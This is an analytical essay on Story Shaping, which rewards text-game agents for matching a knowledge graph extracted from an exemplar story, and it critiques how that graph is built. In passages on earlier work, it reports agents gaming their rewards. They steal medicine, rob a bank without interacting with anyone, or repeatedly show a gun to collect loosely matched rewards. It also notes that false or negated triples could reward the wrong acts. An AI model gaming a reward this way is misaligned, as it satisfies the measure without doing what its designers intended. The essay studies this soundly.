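# Rewarding an agent for making its world resemble a story: matching knowledge graphs in Story Shaping

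## The idea: a story as a description of how to do a task

Story Shaping is a method for training an artificial agent to do a task in a particular way. A person or a language model writes a short story in which someone does the task that way. Software turns the story into simple facts, and during training the agent earns extra reward whenever one of those facts becomes true of its own surroundings. Peng, Cui and colleagues introduced the method at the Georgia Institute of Technology in *Story Shaping* (2023) and tested it on text games, in which a player reads a description of a place and types short commands.

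Story Shaping addresses a problem in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Rewarding an agent for a result is fairly easy, but that reward contains no information about how the agent should achieve the result, which people often care about too.

The paper's main example is *9:05*, a five-minute text game that Adam Cadre wrote in 2000. A man wakes to a ringing telephone and has to go to work. In the version that Peng and colleagues used, the player can leave the house and go straight to work, which wins the game at once. He can also change his clothes, take a shower and eat something first. These acts don't affect the outcome, and during training only arriving at work scores, so an agent that learns from this score alone skips them.

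Whether that is a failure of common sense depends on what one wants from the agent. In the game session that Cobbett reprints in *Crapshoot*, a PC Gamer column, the caller is shouting about a presentation that was due to start at nine o'clock, and a man in that position might well skip breakfast. The detour is right because the person who wrote the exemplar story, the short text that shows how the task should go, wants a morning that includes breakfast and a shower.

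### Text games as decision problems

Peng and colleagues model a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting in steps with incomplete information. They write it as the tuple ⟨S, P, A, O, Ω, R, γ⟩. S is the set of possible game states. Each state specifies the whole situation, including the man's location, what he carries, and what is in every room. P gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action. A is the vocabulary the agent uses to compose commands, which are one to five tokens (roughly, words) long. O is the set of observations, which are pieces of text, and Ω gives the probability of each observation. R is the reward function, and γ is the discount factor.

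"Partially observable" means that the text on the screen shows only some of the game's state. In *9:05*, for example, a corpse lies under the bed from the first turn, but the description of the bedroom doesn't mention it. A player who never looks there can get to the office without knowing about it.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, π(o) → a. The agent searches for the policy with the greatest expected future reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so distant rewards count for less. Peng and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.9 and made a win worth 5 points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route reaches the win in five steps and the route through the kitchen and bathroom takes eleven. At the start, the direct route is worth 5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 2.95 and the longer one 5 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 1.57. A human player can freely choose to do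 the optional acts on the longer route, but they reduce the agent's discounted reward by nearly half, so an agent that skips them has solved the problem as the designers posed it.

One remedy is to reward the agent directly for the shower and the Pop-Tart. Peng and colleagues built a version of the game that gives 2 points for each, but they used it only to score agents after training. To train this way, a designer would have to think of every act that matters in every game and write code to detect it. Story Shaping instead uses an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself rather than receiving it from the game. A direct forerunner, the text-game agent by Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2020), received intrinsic reward for adding anything new to its record of the world. Story Shaping adds a reward for new entries that the exemplar story leads one to expect.

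That record is a knowledge graph, which is a set of triples of the form (subject, relation, object). For example, (You, in, kitchen) means that the player is in the kitchen. The subject and object are entities, meaning people, things or places, and the relation is the label that links them. Text-game agents already kept such graphs before Story Shaping, because the screen describes only the current room and the agent needs some memory of the others. These graphs are useful for computing reward because a program can compare two sets of triples by checking which ones they share, without interpreting what the triples mean.

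Before training, software extracts a story graph from the exemplar story, using a technique that marks who did what to whom in each sentence. For example, "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (You, DRINK, coffee) and (You, in, kitchen). During training, the agent builds a second graph, the world graph, from what it observes and does. Whenever the world graph gains a triple that the story graph also contains, the agent receives a match reward on top of the game's own score. If the agent drinks coffee, (You, DRINK, coffee) enters the world graph and earns it this reward. The agent also receives a smaller exploration reward for recording any new fact, whether or not the story contains it.

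### From many stories to one

Mark Riedl, the senior member of the group, had studied stories as a source of reward for some years. In 2016 he and Brent Harrison published several papers on the subject, two of which are relevant here. The first, *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), uses a small grid world with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy, where the agent must bring medicine home. An agent rewarded only for obtaining the strong drugs will tend to steal them, since theft takes the fewest actions.

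Harrison and Riedl rewarded an agent for following the events of a story. They drew a plot graph by hand, showing which events must come before others and which can never occur in the same story. The graph generated 213 acceptable stories about buying medicine, which they unfolded into a tree of 827 nodes, each representing one story up to that point. The agent earned a base reward of 10 for reaching a new event, weighted by the share of stories in which that event occurs, and −1 for everything else. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent visited the clinic, withdrew money and paid. When both attempts to get a prescription failed, it bought the weaker drugs and went home.

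No storytellers took part in that experiment. In the second paper, *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), a system called Quixote derived the reward from 60 crowd workers' accounts of a bank robbery. The results without stories show most clearly what behavior a goal alone produces.

With a reward for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested the robber before he took anything. When the reward was for the robber leaving with the money, he walked in, emptied the cash register and left without interacting with anyone.

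Quixote matched the 97 possible actions to plot events by comparing numerical representations of the words. When Harrison and Riedl did the matching by hand, the agent acted out a plot from the collection. When they allowed loose matches, the single act of showing the gun to the bank teller earned rewards for many different plot events. That behaviour was still consistent with the stories by their definition, though they concede that it would probably look unnatural to people.

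Story Shaping needs only one story, while the older technique needed dozens. It also trains a single policy, whereas the older agent in effect solved a series of smaller problems, each about getting from one plot event to the next. Quixote kept the tree of plots inside the agent's state partly because, without a record of progress, an agent rewarded for entering the bank could go in and out forever. Story Shaping drops both the tree and the order of events it recorded.

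Using a single story instead of a collection has a drawback, though this is an inference and not something Peng and colleagues measured. A collection shows roughly which events people agree on. Quixote discarded sentences that resembled no others, and the pharmacy agent earned more for events that most stories included. Scheherazade, the earlier system that built plot graphs from crowd-written accounts, worked for topics on which people generally agree about the main events, according to DARPA's *Sociocultural training*. With a single story, there are no others to compare it with, so the author's mistakes and quirks count as much as the essential events.

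Story Shaping can also be compared with learning from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, usually in the agent's own environment or one very like it, and the agent tries to recover the policy behind the recorded steps. The record normally has to be complete, and every step must be one the agent could take. When Cobbett played *9:05*, he had to put down the wallet, the keys and his clothes before he could shower, and then he discovered that he was still wearing a watch. A demonstration would include all these steps, whereas an exemplar story can just mention a shower, and its author need never have seen the game. The agent finds the missing steps by trial and error. Some parts of the story may be impossible in the game. For example, ChatGPT, which Peng and colleagues also used as a storyteller, included a cup of coffee in its version of the morning, but *9:05* has no coffee.

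### Five premises

Peng and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a numbered argument. A reconstruction of it needs five premises:

1. A story carries tacit knowledge of how to act.
2. The graph that software extracts from the story keeps that knowledge.
3. The agent's world graph reflects its environment. If it contains (You, in, kitchen), the agent is in the kitchen.
4. Equal triples mean the same thing in both graphs.
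5. Raising the overlap between the graphs means acting as the storyteller intended.

If all five premises hold, an agent that learns to collect match rewards learns to do the task in the storyteller's way. If one fails, training may not reveal it, because the agent receives the same reward for a triple whether or not the triple has kept its meaning. The robber who kept showing his gun is an example from the older system, where something close to premise 4 failed.

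### What storytellers leave unsaid

Premise 1 is about people and texts, and it predates the method. *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, a paper from the same line of work, argues that machines should learn human values because programmers cannot list them exhaustively. In a 2016 Georgia Tech press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl proposed stories as the most expedient way to do this "in the absence of a human user manual". The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* describes tacit knowledge as rules that people feel they know instinctively but find difficult to explain.

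This is plausible, but "tacit knowledge" covers two things here. A story can convey a rule by example without stating it. In the exemplar story for *9:05*, the narrator eats a Pop-Tart and takes a shower before work, and a reader gathers that this is how one starts the day. A story also relies on knowledge the reader must already have, such as that one undresses to shower, that food is in the kitchen, and that one dresses again before going out. Peng and colleagues count this as an advantage of stories, which can be brief because the teller leaves out common knowledge that any listener can supply.

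The agent does not share that stock of knowledge, at least not in the way a human listener does. It can learn what the story leaves out only where the game enforces it. *9:05* does not let a man shower with his watch on or leave the house naked, so an agent seeking a reward will stumble on the right steps. But Peng and colleagues list changing clothes among the optional acts, and their exemplar story does not mention clothes. A human listener would assume that a man who has just showered does not put his muddy trousers back on, but neither the game's score nor the story graph gives the agent any reason to avoid this. A storyteller who wants the man to change has to put the clothes in the story, as Peng and colleagues did in another one, about a "refined man", which includes a shower, the toilet, appropriate clothes and breakfast.

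So premise 1 holds for what a story describes, but not for much of what the storyteller leaves out as obvious. The storyteller has to guess which of those obvious things the environment will require, and that takes some of the knowledge of the environment that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

It is also unclear how much one story can show about doing a task. Peng and colleagues print three answers that ChatGPT gave when they described the bedroom in *9:05* and asked what the speaker would do before going to work. All three include the bathroom and the keys. Only one includes getting dressed, only one includes exercise, and none includes eating, although the human-written story begins with it. All three routines are reasonable, but an agent that learns from only one will learn that author's routine, and it can't tell from the text which steps are common and which are personal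 habits.

The knowledge in a story doesn't have to be morally good, either. For a fantasy game, Peng and colleagues wrote an exemplar story about a thug who kills a watchmaker in revenge, and it carries knowledge of how to act just as the breakfast story does. Under Premise 1, the agent gets the storyteller's way of doing things, and whether that way is considerate or safe depends entirely on who writes the story.

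Cadre's game shows how filling in unstated details can go wrong. The man who wakes up in the bedroom is a burglar who fell asleep after killing the owner, whose corpse is under the bed. The player wrongly assumes that the bedroom, the wallet and the job are the burglar's rather than the dead man's. When the burglar turns up at the office, the boss does not recognise him and he goes to prison for life. Cobbett points out that nothing the game states about this is false; the player makes the mistake by relying on ordinary knowledge of bedrooms and mornings. Peng and colleagues count arrival at work as a win, and their exemplar story describes an ordinary working day. Following that story would nearly always be sensible, but in the published game it leads to the life sentence.

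## The story graph: what is taken from the text and what is lost

Premise 2 is that the story graph keeps what the exemplar story contains about how to act. The agent never reads the story, so if the software fails to turn something into a triple, the agent can't learn it from the story, even if it is obvious to a human reader.

### Labelling the sentence

The extraction begins with semantic role labelling, which marks, for each verb, who did what to whom, where and when. The labels come from PropBank, a collection of annotated text that Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury described in *The Proposition Bank* (2005). They labelled every verb in a large body of Wall Street Journal articles by hand-correcting the output of a rule-based program.

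PropBank numbers the participants of each verb. Arg0 is generally whoever acts, and Arg1 is whatever the action affects. Higher numbers mean different things for different verbs. Each distinct use of a verb has its own entry, called a frameset, so "decline" has one for income going down and another for a spokesman refusing to comment. In 2005 PropBank had just over 4,500 framesets for about 3,300 verbs. By 2019 it had 10,687 for 5,649 verbs, according to Di Fabio, Conia and Navigli in *VerbAtlas* (2019).

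PropBank also has general tags that can go with any verb, including tags for place, time, manner, cause, negation and modal verbs such as "would" and "may". In "John didn't eat his peas", an example from Palmer and colleagues, John is Arg0, the peas are Arg1, and "n't" has a negation tag, so the labels distinguish eating the peas from not eating them. Of these general tags, Peng and colleagues mention using only place and time.

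To label new text, they used BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model than ChatGPT, with one added layer that assigns the labels. According to the main text, this labeller was trained on VerbAtlas, a second inventory of verbs. According to the more detailed appendix, it was trained on OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of text with PropBank labels, and they added VerbAtlas afterwards through a lookup table.

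Peng and colleagues call this type of labeller the state of the art for English. The developers of AllenNLP, the software library their code uses, make that claim only for newswire sentences. The page for the package they used, *Semantic Role Lableing with BERT* (sic), lists a ready-made version with F1 scores of 95.5 for identifying the right use of the verb and 86.0 for the participants and other arguments. F1 scores run to 100 and fall when a program assigns wrong labels or misses right ones.

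Peng and colleagues give no such score for exemplar stories, and labellers tend to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Di Fabio and colleagues tested one that scored 90.0 on text similar to its training material and 79.7 on text from other sources. A few wrong labels may not matter much in a long document, but the exemplar story for *9:05* is a single sentence, so one mistake could remove a large part of the graph.

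### From framesets to VerbAtlas frames

VerbAtlas groups verbs by meaning. Di Fabio and colleagues built it by hand, sorting the 13,767 verb meanings in WordNet, a dictionary database of synonym sets, into 466 frames. Two meanings belong in the same frame if the actions have similar participants and a similar purpose. The KILL frame includes "kill" and "slaughter", and EAT includes "eat", "devour" and "pig". The frames share 25 roles with readable names such as Agent, Patient and Location. Three linguists who had not done the sorting checked a sample of 1,000 pairings, and the team kept moving verbs between frames until the linguists' agreement reached 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

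In Story Shaping, the frame's name becomes the relation in the triple. Peng and colleagues justify the lookup from PropBank to VerbAtlas by stating that "for every VerbAtlas class, there is only one PropBank frame". *Guiding Neural Story Generation with Reader Models* (2021), an earlier paper by Peng, Riedl and others, contains the same claim.

It is wrong as stated. PropBank defines its framesets verb by verb, so KILL, which includes both "kill" and "slaughter", must correspond to at least two. The totals don't fit either, because Navigli reported more than 5,000 manual mappings to PropBank when he announced the resource, an average of over ten for each of the 466 frames.

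The mistake doesn't break the procedure, because the software goes the other way, from a frameset to a frame, and Di Fabio and colleagues mapped each frameset in their data to a frame. But a reader who accepts the claim would miss that many verbs share a relation. A story in which someone devours a Pop-Tart and a story in which someone eats one give the same triple. This helps when the two graphs would otherwise use different words for the same act, but the graph also loses some of what the verb conveys in the story.

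VerbAtlas contains some of the common knowledge that storytellers leave out. Its entry for "eat in" includes home as the location, and its entry for "deliver", in the sense of a supermarket delivering, lists groceries as the thing delivered. It has 2,979 labels like these. Peng and colleagues mention VerbAtlas's rich content as a benefit of the mapping, but their worked example uses only the frame's name.

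### "I drink coffee in the kitchen"

In the example sentence "I drink coffee in the kitchen", the labeller identifies the verb as drink.01, the first frameset for "drink". It marks "I" as Arg0, "coffee" as Arg1 and "in the kitchen" as a place. The lookup table maps drink.01 to the frame DRINK. The program then puts the frame between the two participants to make (You, DRINK, coffee), and turns the place into a second triple, (You, in, kitchen).

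The published description doesn't fully account for this result. The sentence has "I", but the labelled version has "You", and Peng and colleagues don't explain where the change happens. They also write that "themes and attributes" become the entities. This fits another of their examples, "Jenny lived in Georgia", in which Jenny is the Theme and Georgia the Attribute, but it doesn't obviously fit drinking. The closest frame whose roles Di Fabio and colleagues list is EAT, which has an Agent and a Patient but no Theme. The rule in the code must be broader than the one in the paper.

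Turning the place tag into (You, in, kitchen) requires a small inference, because the tag says where the drinking happens and the triple says where the drinker is. These are usually the same place, but other people may be there too. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), a paper on memory for language models, uses the sentence "Officers captured Sarah at the Sepulveda on-ramp of the 405". If the program assigned the place only to whoever performs the action, the graph would locate the officers but not Sarah.

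Splitting the sentence into two triples also loses the fact that the coffee was drunk in the kitchen, which may have mattered to the storyteller. An agent that drinks its coffee in the living room and later walks through the kitchen makes both triples true.

### The verb as a relation

Peng and colleagues give three reasons for recording an action's verb rather than only its results, such as an empty cup. First, the program often lacks information about what an action changes, and DRINK can stand in for the unknown effects, such as the coffee having been drunk. Second, the verb records that the action took place. Third, some actions only remove facts. If a character destroys a vase, the vase and all its relations disappear, and without (You, DESTROY, vase) the graph would contain no trace of the event.

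This works well as a record of actions but less well as a stand-in for their effects, because the program can't infer anything from the word DRINK. *What Happened?* (2018) describes a system called ProComp that looks up each verb in a lexicon listing what is true before and after the action. A program with such a lexicon could recognise an effect even if a different action had produced it.

Story Shaping can't use a verb triple to reward an agent for getting the same result through a different action. Suppose a character opens a window because the room is hot. The story graph records the opening of the window, so an agent that cools the room by switching on a fan gets no match reward for it. The stated aim is to make the agent's world resemble the story's, but to match an action, the agent has to do the same kind of thing to the same object. This hardly matters in *9:05*, because the storyteller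 wants the man to eat breakfast, not merely for the food to be gone.

The graph also contains only positive relations. The method has no triple for what someone didn't do or what is no longer the case.

### No order of events

Peng and colleagues leave the order of events out of the story graph. They argue that some events can happen in any order, and that where the environment requires a particular order, the agent will discover it by trial and error. A fixed order could also leave the agent stuck when a story includes something impossible in its world. For example, an agent that had to drink coffee before leaving a house with no coffee could never leave.

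Inferring the order of events from the text would be unreliable anyway. ProComp links events in the order the text mentions them and assumes they happened in that order. In one of the exemplar stories for Story Shaping, a man with a cold drinks hot water, "but it didn't help after taking a shower". The text mentions the shower last, though the man takes it before he finds that he is no better.

However, an agent can learn by trial and error only the order that the game enforces. In another exemplar story, an adventurer collects a sword, a shield, armour and a bow to defend himself, and only then goes to a dungeon for the treasure. All of these actions are optional in the game. An agent that took the treasure first and went back for the sword would produce the same triples. Collecting the equipment is a precaution only if it comes first, and the graph does not record that order.

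The missing order also makes it unclear which places belong in the graph. Peng and colleagues describe the graph as containing the relations that hold at the end of the story, plus the record of events. This story ends with the adventurer in a meadow, so a strict reading would exclude the armoury and the dungeon as locations, even though the storyteller wants to send the agent there. If the program keeps every location, the graph places the adventurer in all three at once. Keeping them all seems more useful for rewarding the agent, but the one-sentence coffee example doesn't show which approach they use.

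### Sentences that don't fit

"I drink coffee in the kitchen" suits this procedure unusually well because it has a concrete verb, someone who acts and an object. Many sentences in the exemplar stories are harder to process, including some in the story that Peng and colleagues wrote for *9:05*. The table below also includes a line from a thief's story in *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer in Open-Ended Text Worlds* by Cui, Peng and Riedl (2024), who reused Story Shaping to train several characters.

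The triples in the table are inferred from the published rules and are not software output. START, TAKE, AVOID and GO are illustrative names and may differ from the actual VerbAtlas frame names.

| Sentence | Triple on a literal reading | What the triple leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "I start my day with a Pop-Tart breakfast" | (You, START, day) | The Pop-Tart, the eating, and the fact that breakfast comes before the shower |
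| "I may also take a cup of coffee" | (You, TAKE, cup of coffee) | The fact that the coffee is optional and comes before leaving home |
| "avoid the priest" | (You, AVOID, priest) | The reason, which is that a knight is nearby |
| "I stealthily go to the Sermon Hall" | (You, GO, Sermon Hall) | The stealth, and the fact that the thief takes the gold afterwards |
| "John didn't eat his peas" | (John, EAT, peas) | The negation |

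The Pop-Tart sentence has no verb for eating. Its verbs are "waking", "start", "followed" and "commencing", while the breakfast and the shower are nouns. VerbAtlas originally covered only verbs. *Exploring Non-Verbal Predicates in Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) later added 5,334 noun meanings to it by looking for nouns that name events and are related to a verb already in a frame. That could help with "shower", which is also a verb. The program would still have to infer that the narrator eats the Pop-Tart.

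On a literal reading, then, an agent that eats the Pop-Tart adds a triple like (You, EAT, Pop-Tart) to its world graph, and nothing in the story graph matches it. But the agent that Peng and colleagues trained on this story, which is behind one of their main results, usually did eat the Pop-Tart and take the shower. Their story graph therefore probably contained triples that a literal reading doesn't produce. They say the graph includes details inferred from the story's events, but they don't describe how the program infers them. Someone may also have corrected the triples by hand. The graph isn't printed, so there is no way to tell.

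Pronouns cause a similar problem. The exemplar story for a game about shopping has the line "Once I have tried on the clothes, I will purchase them". Palmer and colleagues note that PropBank doesn't mark which words refer to the same thing. Unless another program replaces "them" with "clothes", the second half of the sentence produces a triple about buying "them", which is unlikely to match anything in the game. The loss is small here because obtaining the clothes wins the game anyway.

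#### Possibility

ChatGPT wrote the sentence about the cup of coffee. PropBank has a tag for "may", but the triple has no place for it, so an optional act looks the same as a required one. This is harmless in *9:05*, where there is no coffee to take, but the shopping game lets the player buy some. In one of ChatGPT's stories for that game, the narrator may want to stop for a coffee or a snack. Read literally, the graph contains a coffee that the agent should get, with nothing to mark it as less important than trying on the clothes.

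Losing a modal expression is sometimes harmless. The human-written story for the same game begins with someone who needs to obtain a coupon. If the program drops the need but keeps the coupon, the agent gets a reward for obtaining it, as the storyteller intended.

#### Negation and avoidance

The thief in the story by Cui and colleagues steals the donations from the sermon hall but avoids the priest. "Avoid" is an ordinary verb with an object, so the sentence gets no negation tag and yields a complete triple. But the triple is useless as a source of reward. To earn the match reward, the agent would have to add (You, AVOID, priest) to its world graph, and avoiding someone in a text game mostly means not typing certain commands. The agent also loses no reward if it walks up to the priest.

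Cui and colleagues print a list of rewarded behaviours for each character, which they present as the result of the triples. The thief's list has six items, including taking the donations and hitting a fisherman. It omits the priest and the dungeon, both of which he avoids. Elsewhere in the paper they describe their rewards as crafted by hand, so people may have chosen the items. The lists still show what remains of a story after it is turned into a set of positive goals. One character, a hoarder, "accidentally" steps on a bug, and hitting a bug becomes a rewarded behaviour. The adventurer buys a sword and the thief steals the donations, but both acts become "get", which removes the difference between buying and stealing that was the whole point of the earlier pharmacy experiment.

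Losing an explicit "not" could do more damage. If the program keeps only the verb, the participants, the place and the time, then "I did not hit the watchmaker" becomes (You, HIT, watchmaker), and the agent gets a reward for doing what the storyteller said they did not do. Peng and colleagues don't describe how they handle negation. Their human-written stories hardly test it, since the verb in the statement that hot water "didn't help" has no object and probably gives no complete triple.

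Those stories do contain a subtler kind of negation. A lazy bum wants to do as little as possible and "only" stops at the town square to take some donations. The graph can show that he takes the donations but not that he does nothing else, so an agent that took the donations and then looted the rest of the town would match it just as well.

#### Manner

In one of the stories by Peng and colleagues, a thief goes stealthily to the Sermon Hall. PropBank would tag "stealthily" as manner, but the triple again leaves it out. If the game has no way to move stealthily, the omission doesn't affect the agent. In general, though, adverbs should be useful in a method for teaching an agent how to do something.

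Leaving them out is a choice, and other graphs keep them. *Interactive Machine Comprehension with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2021) describes graphs that are built with the same type of labeller and used to answer questions about a text. In those graphs, the verb and all its participants and modifiers are nodes, the points that the lines connect. "Drink" would have one line to "coffee" and another to "in the kitchen", and it could have further lines to "may" or "not". Story Shaping uses the verb as the line between two nodes, so there is no verb node for a modifier to attach to.

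The richer format would require the agent's world graph to use the same format, so that the two could be compared. The reward would also have to treat a negated act differently from a plain one, so a simple check for shared triples would no longer be enough.

### A few key elements

Peng and colleagues think the graph only has to supply a few key details that draw the agent towards certain actions and places, and they don't claim that it preserves the whole story. The agent collects as many of the rewards as it can.

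This works well when triples are missing. If the program misses the shower, the agent loses one source of reward and the others still work. But it does not help when a triple has lost a qualification such as "may", "accidentally" or "not". The agent is then rewarded for something that was optional, accidental or forbidden, and the other triples do not correct the error.

Storytellers can avoid much of this by writing plainly, and several of the exemplar stories seem to be written that way. Their sentences about the thief getting the gold bars and the thug hitting the watchmaker are already close to game commands, and premise 2 is sound for such sentences. But storytellers who have to write this way need to know how the extraction works, so they can't tell a story as people normally would.

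A language model could replace the labeller and remove some of these difficulties. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* describes PropBank as a limited inventory, whereas a language model isn't tied to a fixed list of verbs. The model could plausibly infer from "a Pop-Tart breakfast" that someone eats a Pop-Tart. Peng and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to extract triples for their fantasy game, and one of their written instructions was to leave out potential actions. In one story, a thief should avoid the dungeon, but the triples ChatGPT returned contain only the gold and its location.

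That omission could have occurred even with a correct reading of the story, because the instructions asked for triples to add to a graph, and a graph of positive facts can't usefully record that the thief should stay out of the dungeon. More accurate extraction would reduce mistakes about who eats what, but an unordered set of positive triples would still give the agent no reason to keep away from the priest.

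## The world graph: what the agent infers about its surroundings

Premise 3 is that the agent's world graph reflects its environment. The agent receives text rather than the true state of the game, and a program turns that text into triples. The match reward depends on those triples, so mistakes in them change what the agent learns. If the program misses something the agent did, the agent gets no reward for it. If the program adds a false triple that is also in the story graph, the agent gets a reward for something that never happened.

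Peng and colleagues started from two existing text-game agents and kept each agent's method of building a graph. They used Q\*BERT for *9:05* and for their games about shopping and seeing a doctor. They used KG-A2C for their fantasy game, which runs on a platform called LIGHT.

### Asking questions about the text

*How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) introduced the agent Q\*BERT. After each command, Q\*BERT receives the description of the current room, a list of what the player is carrying, the game's response, and the command itself. It passes text from the game to ALBERT, a variant of the BERT language model, along with a fixed set of questions. Three cover where the player is, which objects are nearby and what the player is holding, and another covers the attributes of each object.

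The answers become entities, and the questions determine the relations. If ALBERT answers the location question with "kitchen", the program adds (you, in, kitchen). The program links rooms based on the agent's movements. When the agent goes north and reaches a new place, the program links the two places with the relation "north".

ALBERT had already learned to answer questions from SQuAD, a general collection of questions and answers. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained it further on Jericho-QA, a collection they made with Jericho, a framework that lets programs play text games. For each game, one program followed a perfect solution and another explored at random, and both read the correct answers from the game's software. This produced 221,453 question-answer pairs for training and 56,667 for testing. The test pairs came from nine games not used for training.

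### How accurate the answers are

The Jericho-QA test compares ALBERT's answers with the true state of each game, so it is direct evidence on premise 3. The share of answers that matched the correct wording exactly ranged from 8% in *Deephome* to 64% in *Pentari*, with an unweighted average of about 44% over the nine games. A second score, which gives partial credit for shared words, is only slightly higher. In *Zork1*, an early adventure game about collecting treasure, it is 45%, against 40% for exact matches, so most of the wrong answers there must have shared few words with the right ones.

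These figures cover all the questions together, including those about attributes. The attributes come from each game's code, and some are odd, such as "nodwarf" and "lieable". In the sample that Ammanabrolu and colleagues print, the correct attributes of a sheet of paper include "animate". That detail hardly matters for Story Shaping, and ALBERT may do better on more important questions, such as where the agent is, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for each question.

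*9:05* isn't one of the nine test games and was probably in the training set, since Jericho supports it and the researchers describe collecting data from every game in Jericho. If so, ALBERT had learned the correct answers for *9:05* before Story Shaping's agent played it, and the agent's graph of the house may have been unusually accurate. The shopping and doctor games were new, and Peng and colleagues don't report graph accuracy for any of their games.

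Ammanabrolu and colleagues found that Q\*BERT tended to play better in games where ALBERT answered questions more accurately, but the connection in their scores is loose. Q\*BERT did slightly worse than KG-A2C in *Pentari*, where ALBERT was most accurate, and the two agents tied in *Deephome*, where ALBERT was least accurate. Overall, Q\*BERT learned faster than KG-A2C but reached similar final scores in seven of the nine games.

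An agent can play acceptably with a poor graph because it also processes the game's text directly. Story Shaping relies more heavily on the graph because the match reward comes only from the triples, so the text can't make up for an error in them.

### From one step to the next

At each step, the program combines the new answers with the graph from the previous step. Ammanabrolu and colleagues print the graphs from the first five steps of a game of *Zork1*. The table below compares each graph with the one before it, leaving out most attributes and some less important objects.

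| What the agent did | Triples added | Triples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Started west of the house | (you, in, west), (door, in, west), (mailbox, in, west) | None |
| Went north | (you, in, north_of_house), (north_of_house, north, west), (windows, in, north_of_house) | (you, in, west) |
| Went east | (you, in, behind_house), (behind_house, east, north_of_house), (window, in, behind_house) | (you, in, north_of_house) |
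| Opened the window | (windows, is, open) | None of importance |
| Entered the kitchen | (you, in, kitchen), (table, in, kitchen), (behind_house, in, kitchen) | (you, in, behind_house), (windows, is, open) |

The graph records the player's location correctly, except that it shortens "West of House" to "west". Each new location replaces the old one. Facts about other places remain, so the graph still includes the mailbox after the agent walks away from it.

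The other triples are less reliable. When the agent opens a small window behind the house, the program instead marks the boarded-up windows on the north side as open. It deletes this triple one step later, although the description of the kitchen includes the small open window. In the kitchen, the program records the table but misses the sack and the bottle on it.

The triple (behind_house, in, kitchen) probably records that the agent reached the kitchen by going "in" from behind the house. If so, the program uses the same label for both a direction and a location, and read as a location, "in" would put the back garden inside the kitchen. A program that checks for identical triples can't tell the two meanings apart, though a person can.

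Suppose someone in an exemplar story opened the windows on the north side, and the story's graph contained (windows, is, open). The agent in this example would have earned the match reward by opening a different window, and also the exploration reward, because the false triple was new.

The published rules cover which triples to add but not when to remove one. The table shows that the program does remove some, but there is no example of an object passing from one holder to another. If an agent picks up a sword in an armoury, the rules add (you, have, sword), but it is unclear from them whether (sword, in, armoury) is then removed. The rules and the printed graphs also use different relations for the same kind of fact. The rules would record a lamp in the kitchen as (kitchen, has, lamp), while the graphs would use (lamp, in, kitchen).

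### Extracting triples from sentences

*Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) describes how KG-A2C, the older agent, builds its graph. The agent uses open information extraction, which takes triples from sentences without a list of permitted relations, so the relation is usually in the sentence's own words. For example, "A lantern is on the trophy case" might become (lantern, is on, trophy case).

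Text games contain a lot of semi-structured text that this software wasn't designed for, so Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht added rules. The program collects nouns and adjectives from the description and tries the command "examine" on each. If the game accepts the word, the program treats it as an object. It links objects the player is carrying to a node called "you" and the rest to the current room. Another rule records how rooms connect, much as in Q\*BERT.

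The rules produce some strange objects. In a transcript of *Zork1*, the objects outside the white house include "boarded", "small" and "white", and at one point the agent types "open white". The game probably accepts "white" as short for "white house", which would explain how the word passed the test. The graph then contains the same house under two names.

Peng and colleagues chose KG-A2C for the fantasy game because they had tuned ALBERT to a different set of games. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves even less evidence about the graph's accuracy, because Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht report their agent's game scores but not how many of its triples were true.

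### What the agent can name

Besides supplying rewards, the graph helps the agent choose its next command. A neural network turns the graph into a list of numbers, which the agent uses together with the text. The graph also limits which objects the agent can mention.

Both agents build a command by choosing a template, such as "take ___" or "put ___ on ___", and filling the blanks with words from the game's vocabulary. Jericho's version of *9:05* has 82 templates and 296 words. If every template had two blanks, there would be 82 × 296² ≈ 7.2 million possible commands. The agent uses a graph mask to allow only words for entities in its world graph. With ten such entities, there would be at most 82 × 10² = 8,200 commands.

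The saving is large, but when the program misses an object, the agent now loses the actions that use it as well as a possible reward. If the program overlooks the Pop-Tart in *9:05*, for example, the agent can't type "eat Pop-Tart". Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht reduced this risk by sometimes adding random words to the allowed list. Peng and colleagues describe only the strict version, in which the agent can't choose anything outside the graph.

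Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht tested KG-A2C with and without the mask on 28 games. They report that the mask helped in ten and hurt in six, but by their printed scores it helped in nine and hurt in seven. The biggest loss was in *Deephome*, where the agent averaged 1 point with the mask and 29.2 without it. ALBERT later gave its fewest correct answers on the same game. KG-A2C doesn't use ALBERT, so the software can't explain both results, but the game's text may be hard to turn into a graph.

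### How drinking coffee enters the graph

Peng and colleagues say that (You, DRINK, coffee) enters the world graph when the agent drinks coffee, but they don't explain where this triple comes from. Q\*BERT's questions are about places, possessions and attributes, not about what the agent has just done.

Later papers from the group don't specify whether KG-A2C's graph includes actions. *Thespian* (Cui, Peng and Riedl, 2023) lists the graph's contents as facts about rooms, the objects in them and inventory items, and a 2024 paper by Cui and colleagues on training several characters gives the same list. Neither paper's list mentions actions, but both end with "etc.", so they don't rule them out.

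The simplest explanation is that the program makes the triple from the agent's own command. "Drink coffee" contains a verb and an object, and the command is part of what the agent receives at every step. The program would only need to add "You" and convert "drink" to the VerbAtlas frame DRINK.

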